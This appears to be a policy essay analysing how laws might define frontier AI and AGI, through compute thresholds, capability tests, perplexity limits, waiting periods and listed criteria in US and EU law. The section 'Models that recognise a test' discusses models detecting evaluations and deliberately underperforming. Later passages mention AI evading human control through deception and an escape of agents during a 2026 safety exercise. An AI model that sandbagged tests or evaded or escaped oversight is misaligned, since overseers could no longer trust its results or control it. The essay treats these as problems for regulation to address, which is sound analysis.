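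Anthropic's spending shows that the compute used in one training run now reveals little about a developer's overall work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $110 million a day. At $2 an hour for each chip, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about as much as one day of this spending. The rest pays for serving customers, experiments and training other models. The EU's total for training compute excludes experiments that make later training more efficient, even though they are one of the main reasons that the total can stay low.

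Anthropic supported SB 53 and described its 10^26 threshold as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. That claim promotes Anthropic, which cannot see its competitors' records. His figures about Anthropic's own models are more credible, since the company gave up a commercial secret to publish them.

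David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a threshold of 10^25 a few days earlier. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said it was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 operations used to train leading models, and would burden smaller developers and favor richer laboratories. Both men could be right about the numbers. If some leading models take 10^27 operations to train and Anthropic's take a tenth of that or less, then models of similar ability lie on both sides of 10^26, and a threshold there separates them by how efficiently they were trained.

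The burden on smaller developers depends on the law's other provisions. A run of 10^25 operations costs perhaps $11 million, which a modest start-up can raise. Duties that applied to every developer training at that scale would reach many such companies. Anthropic's recommendation applies only to large developers, so Sacks's objection has much less force against it.

### Ability that no count of training includes

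A growing share of what AI systems can do comes from computation after training. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before it replies does about a hundred times as much arithmetic as one that writes 100, and none of this counts towards a training threshold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of benchmarks rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning. Both the EU and the federal drafts count reinforcement learning towards the training total, so only part of this gain comes from computation that the thresholds leave out. The timing alone is not enough to determine how much each technique contributed.

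Distillation is a way to train a small model on the output of a larger one. The Commission does not count the larger "parent" model's training toward the small model's total. Suppose a developer trained a parent with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, that took 3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The parent then generates a trillion tokens of worked answers, at two operations per parameter for each token, which takes 10^24 operations. Training a small model with 50 billion parameters on those answers takes another 3 × 10^23. The small model's total is 1.3 × 10^24, about 23 times less than its parent's and well below the threshold, although the small model may have learned many of the parent's most valuable skills. If somebody published the answers on the internet first, the Commission would not count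 the compute used to generate them either, and the total would fall to 3 × 10^23. The two federal drafts mention neither distillation nor generated text.

A threshold also cannot reflect how many copies of a model its owner runs. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours did 880,000 hours of work, about a century for a single agent working nonstop. The underlying model's training compute would have been the same if OpenAI had run only one. Someone who wanted to cause harm might care more about the number of agents than the size of the training run, and officials trying to limit that danger would have to look at how much computing power a customer can buy.

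### Compute as a first filter

Critics predicted much of this. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, argued that the relation between computation and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and later evidence has mostly supported her. She wrote that small new models often beat larger old ones, and that techniques applied after training make models more capable in ways that training compute doesn't measure. She also doubted that anyone could predict which dangerous abilities would appear at which scale. If governments used thresholds at all, she wanted them to adjust the thresholds as the field changed and combine them with other measures of risk.

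Defenders of thresholds had already conceded that computation is a poor measure of danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), recommended using it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Tests would then determine which precautions a developer had to take. On this view, a harmless model that exceeds the threshold doesn't undermine the approach, since the tests will clear it.

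That reply deals well with over-inclusion but badly with under-inclusion. A better test can correct a first filter's false alarms, but the cases the filter misses get no further test, so it should err on the side of catching too much. The EU's law comes closest to this, because its threshold is only a presumption that a provider can contest, and the Commission can also bring in a model below the threshold. In SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the number is part of the definition, so a model below it is not a frontier model, whatever its abilities turn out to be.

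The filter, like rules about large companies, gives officials some warning if dangerous abilities appear first in very large models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking skills in October 2026, so the warning might last about that long. However, McCandlish's figures suggest that a new ability could now appear first in an efficient model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

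Lowering the American figure to 10^25 for large developers would fix part of this problem at modest cost, because these companies can afford the paperwork and would know well in advance that the law applied to them. It would not cover the distilled model in the example above, at 1.3 × 10^24. A threshold low enough to cover that model would also cover hundreds of ordinary ones, and separating them would require tests of what each model can do.

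## Thresholds set by tests of ability

Legislators who doubt that training compute is a good proxy could have models tested and apply the law to those that score above a certain level. Like a comparison with people, this needs no theory of general intelligence. But someone still has to choose the questions and decide how much each counts, and the test has to stay reliable once companies have a reason to want a particular result.

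### A score for general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal of this kind. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". This specifies the human standard that the Sanders-Casar bill leaves open. The standard is what one such person can do, not the combined knowledge of many specialists. Hendrycks and colleagues list that person's abilities, test an AI system on each and add up the scores. A total of 100 per cent counts as AGI.

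The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which summarises more than a century of research on intelligence tests. Psychologists gave people many kinds of test and grouped those on which the same people tended to do well. The theory puts the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) starts from an established list of 16 broad abilities and explains that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and defined ten domains from the rest.

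Each domain is worth 10 points. The table gives an example of a task from each, with the points that two OpenAI models earned.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
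| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip that fits fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | decide which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
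| Speed | copy as much of a text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. Reasoning has four points for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), two for deduction, two for understanding what other people believe, one for planning and one for adapting to an unstated rule. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and the one for adaptation, so it scored seven out of ten.

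The theory describes how people's scores vary, so the same abilities may not go together in machines. Hendrycks and colleagues don't need them to, because they use the theory as a checklist and test each ability separately. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* counts it as an advantage that psychologists drew up the structure before anyone had an AI system's score to defend, so a developer cannot quietly drop the domains in which its model fails. The choices about weights, how to adapt the tests to machines and who certifies a result are more recent, and the paper asks for them to be disclosed.

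Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. A grader uses the best tests available at the time and rewords the questions in case the developer trained its model on them. This makes cheating harder, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals. In a trial, the prosecution and defence could present different scores, and the statute would give the court no way to choose between them unless it named the grader.

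*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still relied on the 2025 scores in November 2026, although OpenAI and its competitors had released much stronger models by then. Some of that progress could not raise the total score, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem would score no higher than GPT-5 in that domain. A scale that stops at the level of a well-educated adult might identify AGI, but it cannot measure how far a system exceeds people, as a ban on superintelligence would require.

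A law that set its threshold at 100 per cent would also be stricter than the word "adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a full score represents someone who has mastered every domain, not just someone with a college degree. Many graduates would presumably score lower, as would some AI systems that outperform them.

### What equal weights assume

Hendrycks and colleagues gave every domain 10 points to reward breadth, but say other weights could be reasonable. With equal points, an ability's weight depends on how the domains are divided. Three of the ten domains concern memory, so memory is worth three times as much as mathematics. If the two long-term memory domains were merged and the resulting nine weighted equally, GPT-5's score would rise from 57 to 61 per cent. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory does not determine the right weights, because it describes which abilities go together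 in people, not how much each one matters.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory and gives half of its generality score to sensory and motor skills. A system that reasoned perfectly but had no such skills would get 50 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues, who wanted to measure the mind rather than the body, give no points for motor skills.

Adding up points also assumes that strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90 per cent on speed and nothing on long-term memory storage. The system still earns nine points for speed, but Reynolds doubts that a system unable to keep anything from one session to the next is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly objects that an average can hide the complete absence of an ability. Hendrycks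 and colleagues concede that a system could score 90 per cent overall and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten results along with the total.

If an examiner instead multiplied the ten domain scores and took the tenth root, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, because each scored zero on memory storage. An examiner could also set a minimum for every ability. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) ties labels such as "Baby AGI" and "Full AGI" to sets of numerical minimums, which examiners would publish in advance and could raise over time.

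Setting a minimum score for each ability fits the idea of general intelligence better than adding the scores together, but it would work badly as the trigger for a ban. A developer could stay legal by leaving one ability just below its minimum, for example by selling a model without lasting memory and letting customers add it. To stay below a limit on the total score, a developer would have to give up many points, so the total may be safer for a law, even though it is cruder.

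Legislators would also have to decide whether examiners should test a model alone or with its usual tools. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers work around a model's weaknesses, for example by giving it very long documents to make up for its lack of lasting memory, or a search engine to correct the facts it invents. They regard these workarounds as hiding the weaknesses. That makes sense for measuring the model, but a law is concerned with what people can do with it, and the workarounds don't make it less useful to a criminal. GPT-5 lost ten points on memory storage alone.

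### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed replacing a single threshold with "Levels of AGI", which rate a system by how well it performs and how general it is. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel summarise the upper levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The lower levels are "Emerging" systems and programs with no AI.

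A legislator could attach light duties to one level and heavy ones to the next. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe the proposal as allowing each level its own measurements, risks and way for people to work with the system. But percentiles are hard to establish. Among 100 skilled translators, the 99th percentile depends on one or two people, and an examiner would need a much larger sample to be confident of it. The examiner would then have to repeat this for most of the tasks that skilled adults do, and "most tasks" raises the same counting problem here as in a statute.

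According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also objected that the framework treats systems as either narrow or general, and proposed five degrees of generality instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that the framework has no set procedure for revision and remains tied to its authors' laboratory. That matters little for research, but a company could reasonably object if a competitor's staff could change the standard it had to meet.

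Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report that, under the framework, systems of about 2024 reached only the "Emerging" level. In May 2026, Google DeepMind published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which proposes a new list of the human mental abilities that an AGI should match. The paper says that existing efforts to measure progress do not cover the full breadth of human thinking and lack robust comparisons with human performance, which makes it harder for policymakers to write effective rules. More than two years after proposing the levels, the company therefore still saw a need for the human data required to apply them.

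### Thresholds for one dangerous ability

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from AI that can create a pandemic, attack critical infrastructure or keep itself running indefinitely, and note that such AI could arrive before or after AGI. A law that depended on the total score could therefore take effect too late. Developers have taken a more direct approach in their safety frameworks, which name dangerous abilities and state the precautions a company will take when a model acquires them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require frontier developers to publish such frameworks, as well as system cards, which report on the abilities and risks of particular models.

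Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with existing weapons and a higher one for help with new ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

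These thresholds need no definition of general intelligence, and they measure danger much more directly than a total score does. Somebody still has to judge how different a pathogen must be from known ones to count as new, and how much help a model must give to reach the threshold. When the evidence is unclear, the result depends on who has to prove what. A company can take precautions because it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a prosecutor could not win a conviction on that basis. For milder duties, a statute could presume that a model is dangerous until its developer shows otherwise, much as the EU does with its compute threshold.

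Test scores alone are weak evidence of how much a model would help an amateur. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out that leading models already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory procedure, but few studies had examined whether this helped people in a real laboratory, and those were small or short. The researchers ran a randomised trial with 153 novices, the largest public one of its kind, and registered their analysis plan before they knew which novices had received AI help. Mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of laboratory tasks.

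If a law had drawn its line at expert scores on the written tests, it would have covered models whose practical help to beginners was too small for the trial to detect. However, the trial does not rule out that the models helped. In a trial with two groups of 76 people, if a fifth of those without AI completed the tasks, about two-fifths of those with AI would have to complete them for researchers to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who may know how to use an answer that a beginner could not, or about the much stronger models of late 2026.

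A trial of this kind is better evidence of danger than a written test, but it takes too long to use when deciding whether a company may release a model. This one measured models from mid-2025 and appeared in February 2026, after developers had replaced them. Regulators could use trials to check whether the quicker tests are predictive, and adjust the pass mark when they are not.

### Tests that wear out

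SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, was for some time the standard test of whether AI could do a programmer's work. Each of its 500 problems is a real fault or request from one of 12 public software projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes a set of automatic checks. OpenAI withdrew support for the test in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

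The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so OpenAI examined the problems that models often failed to find out whether the models or the test was at fault. These made up 27.6 per cent of the set, or about 138 problems. In at least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 problems, the checks were faulty and rejected code that worked. A programmer who solved every problem correctly might therefore have scored about 84 per cent. Models had also seen some of the problems and solutions in training, so a pass could reflect memory rather than skill. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which tracks models' results, now labels the test "Flawed".

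If a legislature had written this test into a statute in 2025 and applied the law to models that scored above 85 per cent, the law might have exempted a flawless programming system and covered a mediocre one that had memorised the answers. The legislature would also have had trouble noticing the test's faults. OpenAI had checked the problems by hand before publishing the test, and still found the faults only about eighteen months later.

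A statute could avoid this by leaving the choice of tests to an agency, as Hendrycks and colleagues leave it to the grader. Companies would then be less certain where the threshold was. The agency could reduce that uncertainty by publishing example questions while keeping the actual ones secret, as examination boards do.

### Models that recognise a test

A company that wants to stay below a legal limit has reason to make its model fail the test. A model could also fail without its developer's involvement if it recognised that it was being tested and had learned that a low score was useful.

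Models are getting better at recognizing when they are being evaluated. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki expects such awareness to increase further as models improve. As OpenAI's chief scientist, he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

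A model's awareness that it is being tested undermines some tests more than others. In a test of honesty, a model that recognises the test may behave better than usual. In a test of whether it can design a virus, awareness gives it no new ability, but it could hold back. GPT-6.2 Astra's signs of awareness are not evidence that it held back. They do make a low score on a dangerous task weaker evidence of its ability than a high one, provided it had not seen the questions before.

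Examiners can train the model briefly on the task to bring out abilities that it or its developer has hidden. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that auditors do this to check whether companies are cheating on a different measure. This training requires access to the model itself, which a law would have to grant.

### Deciding which model is stronger

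A law could avoid fixed scores by comparing each model with earlier ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation to limit how fast AI can improve itself. He sees a broad spectrum between AI that writes routine code for its developer and AI that builds its own successor with nobody involved, and he wants a principled line somewhere in between. Under his suggestion, quoted by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

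Like the EU's standard for high-impact capabilities, this trigger compares models with one another, so it needs no human standard and keeps up as models improve. But it requires a measure of "greater" and a model to compare with, and the principle does not name that model. If the comparison is with the company's own previous model, a weak developer that makes a big advance has to wait even though its competitors passed that point long ago. If the comparison is with the best model in the industry, only the leader ever has to wait.

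Pachocki's proposal shows how hard it is to choose a measure. He wants developers to track perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. The measure does not depend on human examinees or a choice of tasks. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki calling it a possible "shared benchmark for general intelligence". Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

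The published data show why such a limit might be useful. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same set of the company's own code. Loss, the logarithm of perplexity, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

But loss can rank models in the wrong order. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss does not reflect anything a model learns in the later stage of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of overall ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better (lower) loss than its o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on the index against o3's 149. Kaplan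 also warns that a limit on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

Companies cannot easily compare their models' perplexity. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict and lowers the perplexity. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could solve this with a shared set of texts, but they also show that a company could cheat by training a model never to write the letter Z. The model would have infinite perplexity, since it would give some correct tokens no chance at all, but it could still be extremely capable. They support a perplexity limit anyway, because auditors would probably notice such crude tricks and could improve the rule over time.

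A company could also avoid a wait by advancing in small steps. If "significantly greater" meant eight points more than the previous model on the index, the Claude models' gains of three and seven points would both fall short, although they total ten. Under a rule based on loss, none of the three models would count as an advance. To make small gains accumulate, a drafter could compare each new model with the last one that had served a waiting period.

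Since the wait is meant to slow AI that improves AI, the best measure would be how much a model speeds up research. Anthropic plans to track this alongside overall ability and the ability to evade monitoring, according to oaoage. Measuring the speedup is difficult even for outsiders with unusual access. The research group METR examined confidential evidence from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative before publication to avoid helping competitors. A regulator could demand the evidence, but it would face the same uncertainty about what the evidence meant.

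A mistake does less harm here than under a ban. A company that waits unnecessarily loses two or three months, and nobody goes to prison, so a rougher measure is easier to defend. Anthropic has begun a trial of such a delay that uses no outside measure. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days wholly inadequate.

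The estimated benefit of a waiting period is modest. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement. A law that covered only "significantly greater" models would cause less delay, because companies could immediately use any improvement below that threshold.

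## Lists of abilities and criteria

A law that relies on a single number, such as a compute threshold or a test score, fails if that number stops being a good guide to danger. Drafters can instead give officials a list of abilities or features to check. This doesn't require a theory of general intelligence, because each item needs only its own test. But the words that join the items, such as "and" or "or", affect the law's reach as much as the items do.

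### "And", "or" and "such as"

Adding an item to the list narrows the law if the drafter joins the items with "and", because a system must then meet all of them, but widens it if the drafter uses "or", because meeting one is enough.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, the May 2024 version of California's SB 1047, which was later vetoed, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough computation to perform about as well as a 2024 model of that size. The performance criterion would have kept strong models covered as developers learned to train them with less computation. The final version dropped it and covered a newly trained model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. At first the cost condition made no difference, because any run of that size cost more than $100 million. But 10^26 operations now cost only about $110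 million, so a further 10% fall in chip rental prices would have begun to exempt models from the bill.

Drafters can leave a list open by introducing it with "such as" or "includes". Courts often treat the examples as a guide to what else belongs. A rule against "vehicles such as cars, vans and motorcycles" in a park would probably cover a lorry but not a pushchair. A list can also consist of factors that an official must weigh, none of which settles the matter alone.

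A rule can also require only some of the items. Suppose a town's dog warden looks for three warning signs. Each sign appears in 80 per cent of dangerous dogs and 10 per cent of harmless ones, and the signs are independent of one another.

| The rule covers a dog that shows | Dangerous dogs covered | Harmless dogs covered |
|---|---|---|
| at least one sign | 99% | 27% |
| at least two signs | 90% | 3% |
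| all three signs | 51% | 0.1% |

If each of three signs appears in 80 per cent of dangerous dogs and 10 per cent of harmless ones, requiring any two signs misses fewer dangerous dogs and wrongly flags fewer harmless ones than relying on a single sign. The advantage shrinks if the signs usually occur together. Growling, snarling and baring teeth, for example, are hardly more evidence together than any one of them alone.

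### The five-part definition of 2018

The John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act defines AI loosely, by listing five kinds of things, any one of which counts as AI. Congress wrote that the term "includes" these five, so the list may not be complete.

Officials can check parts of the list. One item covers systems that improve when they receive more data, which engineers can test by experiment. Another covers systems "designed to think or act like a human" and gives neural networks as an example. Anyone who can read a program's code can tell whether it contains a neural network. But a neural network that sharpens photographs isn't meant to think like a human, so a court would have to decide whether to follow the example or the description.

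Mark Dalton, who analyses the definition in the handbook by Adams and colleagues, finds the rest vague. One item depends on the absence of "significant human oversight", without defining "significant". Another covers techniques that "approximate a cognitive task", which could include basic statistical models and film recommendation programs. Dalton worries about "AI washing", in which people relabel ordinary software as AI to win funding or prestige. Under a law that imposed duties, companies would have the opposite incentive, and the same vague wording would help them describe their AI as ordinary software.

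The item on techniques poses another problem for a regulatory law, because nobody can inspect or license a set of techniques. The other items describe systems, which an inspector can examine.

Congress wrote the list before large language models became common, and Dalton questions whether they fit it comfortably. These models seem to fit easily, since they learn from data and solve tasks that require communication. But the list also covers spam filters, which have been in use for decades. It cannot separate them from the systems that now worry legislators because it doesn't mention the amount of data or computation, or abilities that emerge without anyone designing them.

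In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress dropped the comparisons with people and used an "and" list. The act requires an AI system to perceive an environment, abstract its perceptions into models, and use those models to formulate options for information or action. A thermostat perceives the temperature but builds no model from it, so it should not qualify. However, the act describes a system's output as "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and Nathan Walker points out in the same handbook that the word "generate" is missing. A lawyer could argue that a program that writes essays does none of the three. Someone could correctly reply that a language model predicts each next word, but that describes how the program works, not what its users get from it.

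### The dual-use foundation model of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used a more careful list. "Dual-use" is an older term for things that people can use for good or harm, such as fertiliser, which can also go into weapons. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a "dual-use foundation model" had to have all of these features:

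- its developer trained it on broad data;
- it generally used self-supervision, which means learning by predicting missing parts of the data instead of from labels that people supply;
- it had at least tens of billions of parameters;
- it was applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it performed very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

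The order gave three dangerous abilities as examples of the last feature. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. Or it might evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

An official could count a model's parameters, though "at least tens of billions" leaves some doubt about whether twelve billion is enough. Training records would show whether the developer used self-supervision, but "generally" makes it unclear whether a model trained without it could qualify. "Broad data" and "a wide range of contexts" have no measure, although few people would dispute that an ordinary chatbot meets both criteria.

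The dangerous abilities are much harder to check. Examiners can test for hacking by giving a model software with known flaws. To show that a model substantially helps non-experts make weapons, they would need a months-long trial like the one with 153 laboratory novices. The order's reporting duties depended on training compute alone until the Commerce Department drew up technical conditions.

That stopgap also set a much lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a case the main list missed. A model trained only on genetic sequences would lack two of the general features, broad training data and a wide range of uses, even if it were excellent at designing viruses.

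The drafters made a worse omission by treating size as a requirement for danger, when it is only evidence of it. A model with eight billion parameters fell outside the main list however good it was at hacking, although developers can pass many of a large model's skills to a small one by distillation.

They were more careful about safeguards, and counted a model even if its developer had tried to block the dangerous uses. Otherwise any developer could have taken its model out of the category by adding a filter, and filters don't always last. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, reused the definition, and its *Glossary* notes that people who download an open model can remove superficial safeguards.

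### The harms that the 2023 list left out

Ranjit Singh writes in the handbook by Adams and colleagues that groups concerned with catastrophic risks welcomed the list. Groups working on civil rights, labour and digital justice objected that the order's most concrete category of models concerned only national security. The order left surveillance, discrimination and harm to workers to weaker or more scattered rules. These groups feared that a focus on rare disasters would draw attention away from the everyday harms of AI.

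Singh answers that the definition was meant only for catastrophic risks, not for everything that can go wrong with AI. He recommends it for laws about weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive models, and advises against it for laws about privacy, consumer protection or discrimination at work. The order had separate principles on workers, civil rights and privacy, one of which opposed using AI for undue surveillance of employees.

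This answers the complaint about the definition but not the one about priorities, since an order can define one danger well and make vague promises about the others. Still, adding discrimination to the list of harms would have achieved little. A program that rejects older job applicants may be small and do nothing else, in which case it would not have the general features the definition requires. The phrase "such as" left the list open, but only to other serious risks to security, the economy, health or safety.

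The Center for Data Innovation takes a similar view of current laws. It wants to keep frontier rules separate from rules on discrimination and surveillance, because those harms depend on how people use a system rather than how developers build it. That reasoning is right for a lender that uses software to turn down customers, but less convincing for a chatbot that has its own slant and talks to millions of people.

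### Annex XIII of the EU AI Act

The EU list covers such a chatbot. Annex XIII, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists seven criteria that the European Commission "shall take into account" when considering whether to designate a model below the Act's compute threshold as a systemic risk. The Act's preamble, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for an "overall assessment" of them. A model doesn't have to meet them all, and meeting one doesn't automatically lead to designation.

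| Criterion | What an official can check | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | their number | how many is enough |
| Training data | the number of tokens | how to judge quality |
| Training compute | operations, or estimated cost, time or energy | how much is enough below the Act's threshold |
| Types of input and output | whether the model handles text, images or biological sequences, for example | what counts as the state of the art for each type |
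| Abilities | test results and the tools the model can use | how to measure autonomy and the ability to learn new tasks |
| Reach among businesses | whether it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU | how to count businesses that download an open model without registering |
| Registered end-users | their number | how many is enough |

The first three criteria on the list are not independent, because one can estimate training compute from the number of parameters and tokens. An efficient model may therefore score low on all three at once.

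The criterion on abilities is the closest the Act comes to listing signs of general intelligence. It includes the number of tasks a model can do without further training, its ability to learn new and distinct tasks, and its autonomy. The Commission can weigh these without deciding whether the model is intelligent, but it still needs good tests. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission, finds that safety tests are still in development and proposes using them alongside tests of ability.

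The criteria on users concern a danger that does not require an especially capable model. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Commission, define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. A model that tended to argue against regulating AI might barely influence any one user, but across millions of conversations it could shift public opinion. Röttger and colleagues do not think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they consider it almost certain that reach is already causing harm. They suggest that providers above a certain size report how many monthly users they have.

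The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* calls this phrase vague and notes that older kinds of AI cause many of the same risks. Suppose a mediocre chatbot had 50 million users. The criteria on reach would favour designating it, but the definition would count against this because its risks would not come from advanced abilities. The provider would dispute a designation, but Röttger and colleagues think it would be lawful, since the preamble also mentions models with a significant impact on the market "due to its reach".

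The annex does not name any dangerous ability, such as hacking or designing weapons, although it gives biological sequences as an example of input. It also does not mention where people use a model. A model that helped run three national power grids might have very few registered users. Röttger and colleagues set such critical uses aside, along with the disruption of labour markets, which they attribute to AI in general and not to any particular model.

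A list this open would be unfair in a criminal ban, because a developer could not predict the result. It is more acceptable here because the provider's extra duties apply only after the Commission decides. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

### Dangers that emerged after the list

AI agents, which carry out long tasks using other software, became much more important after the EU adopted the Act in 2024. The European Commission now says that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in designating the models that such agents run on. The annex needed no amendment to allow this, because its criterion on abilities already included both features.

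Executive Order 14110 named a danger even earlier by listing evasion of human control when NTIA called this an "as-yet speculative" risk and said it could not yet discuss the subject in depth. The escape of OpenAI's agents during a safety exercise in 2026 made the risk much less speculative, but President Trump had already revoked the order, so nobody learned whether officials could have applied the item to a real model.

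The EU's list of prohibited AI practices is closed, so officials cannot add to it by interpretation. In 2024 it did not include "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, and legislators had to amend the Act to ban them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* press release records the final vote as 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), more than two years after the Act entered into force.

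Governments disagreed about adding the item. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Ireland supported a new prohibition, while Finland objected that additions would delay the wider amendment and make the law less predictable. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, complained that legislators had rushed the ban and ignored the Act's procedure for reviewing its prohibitions.

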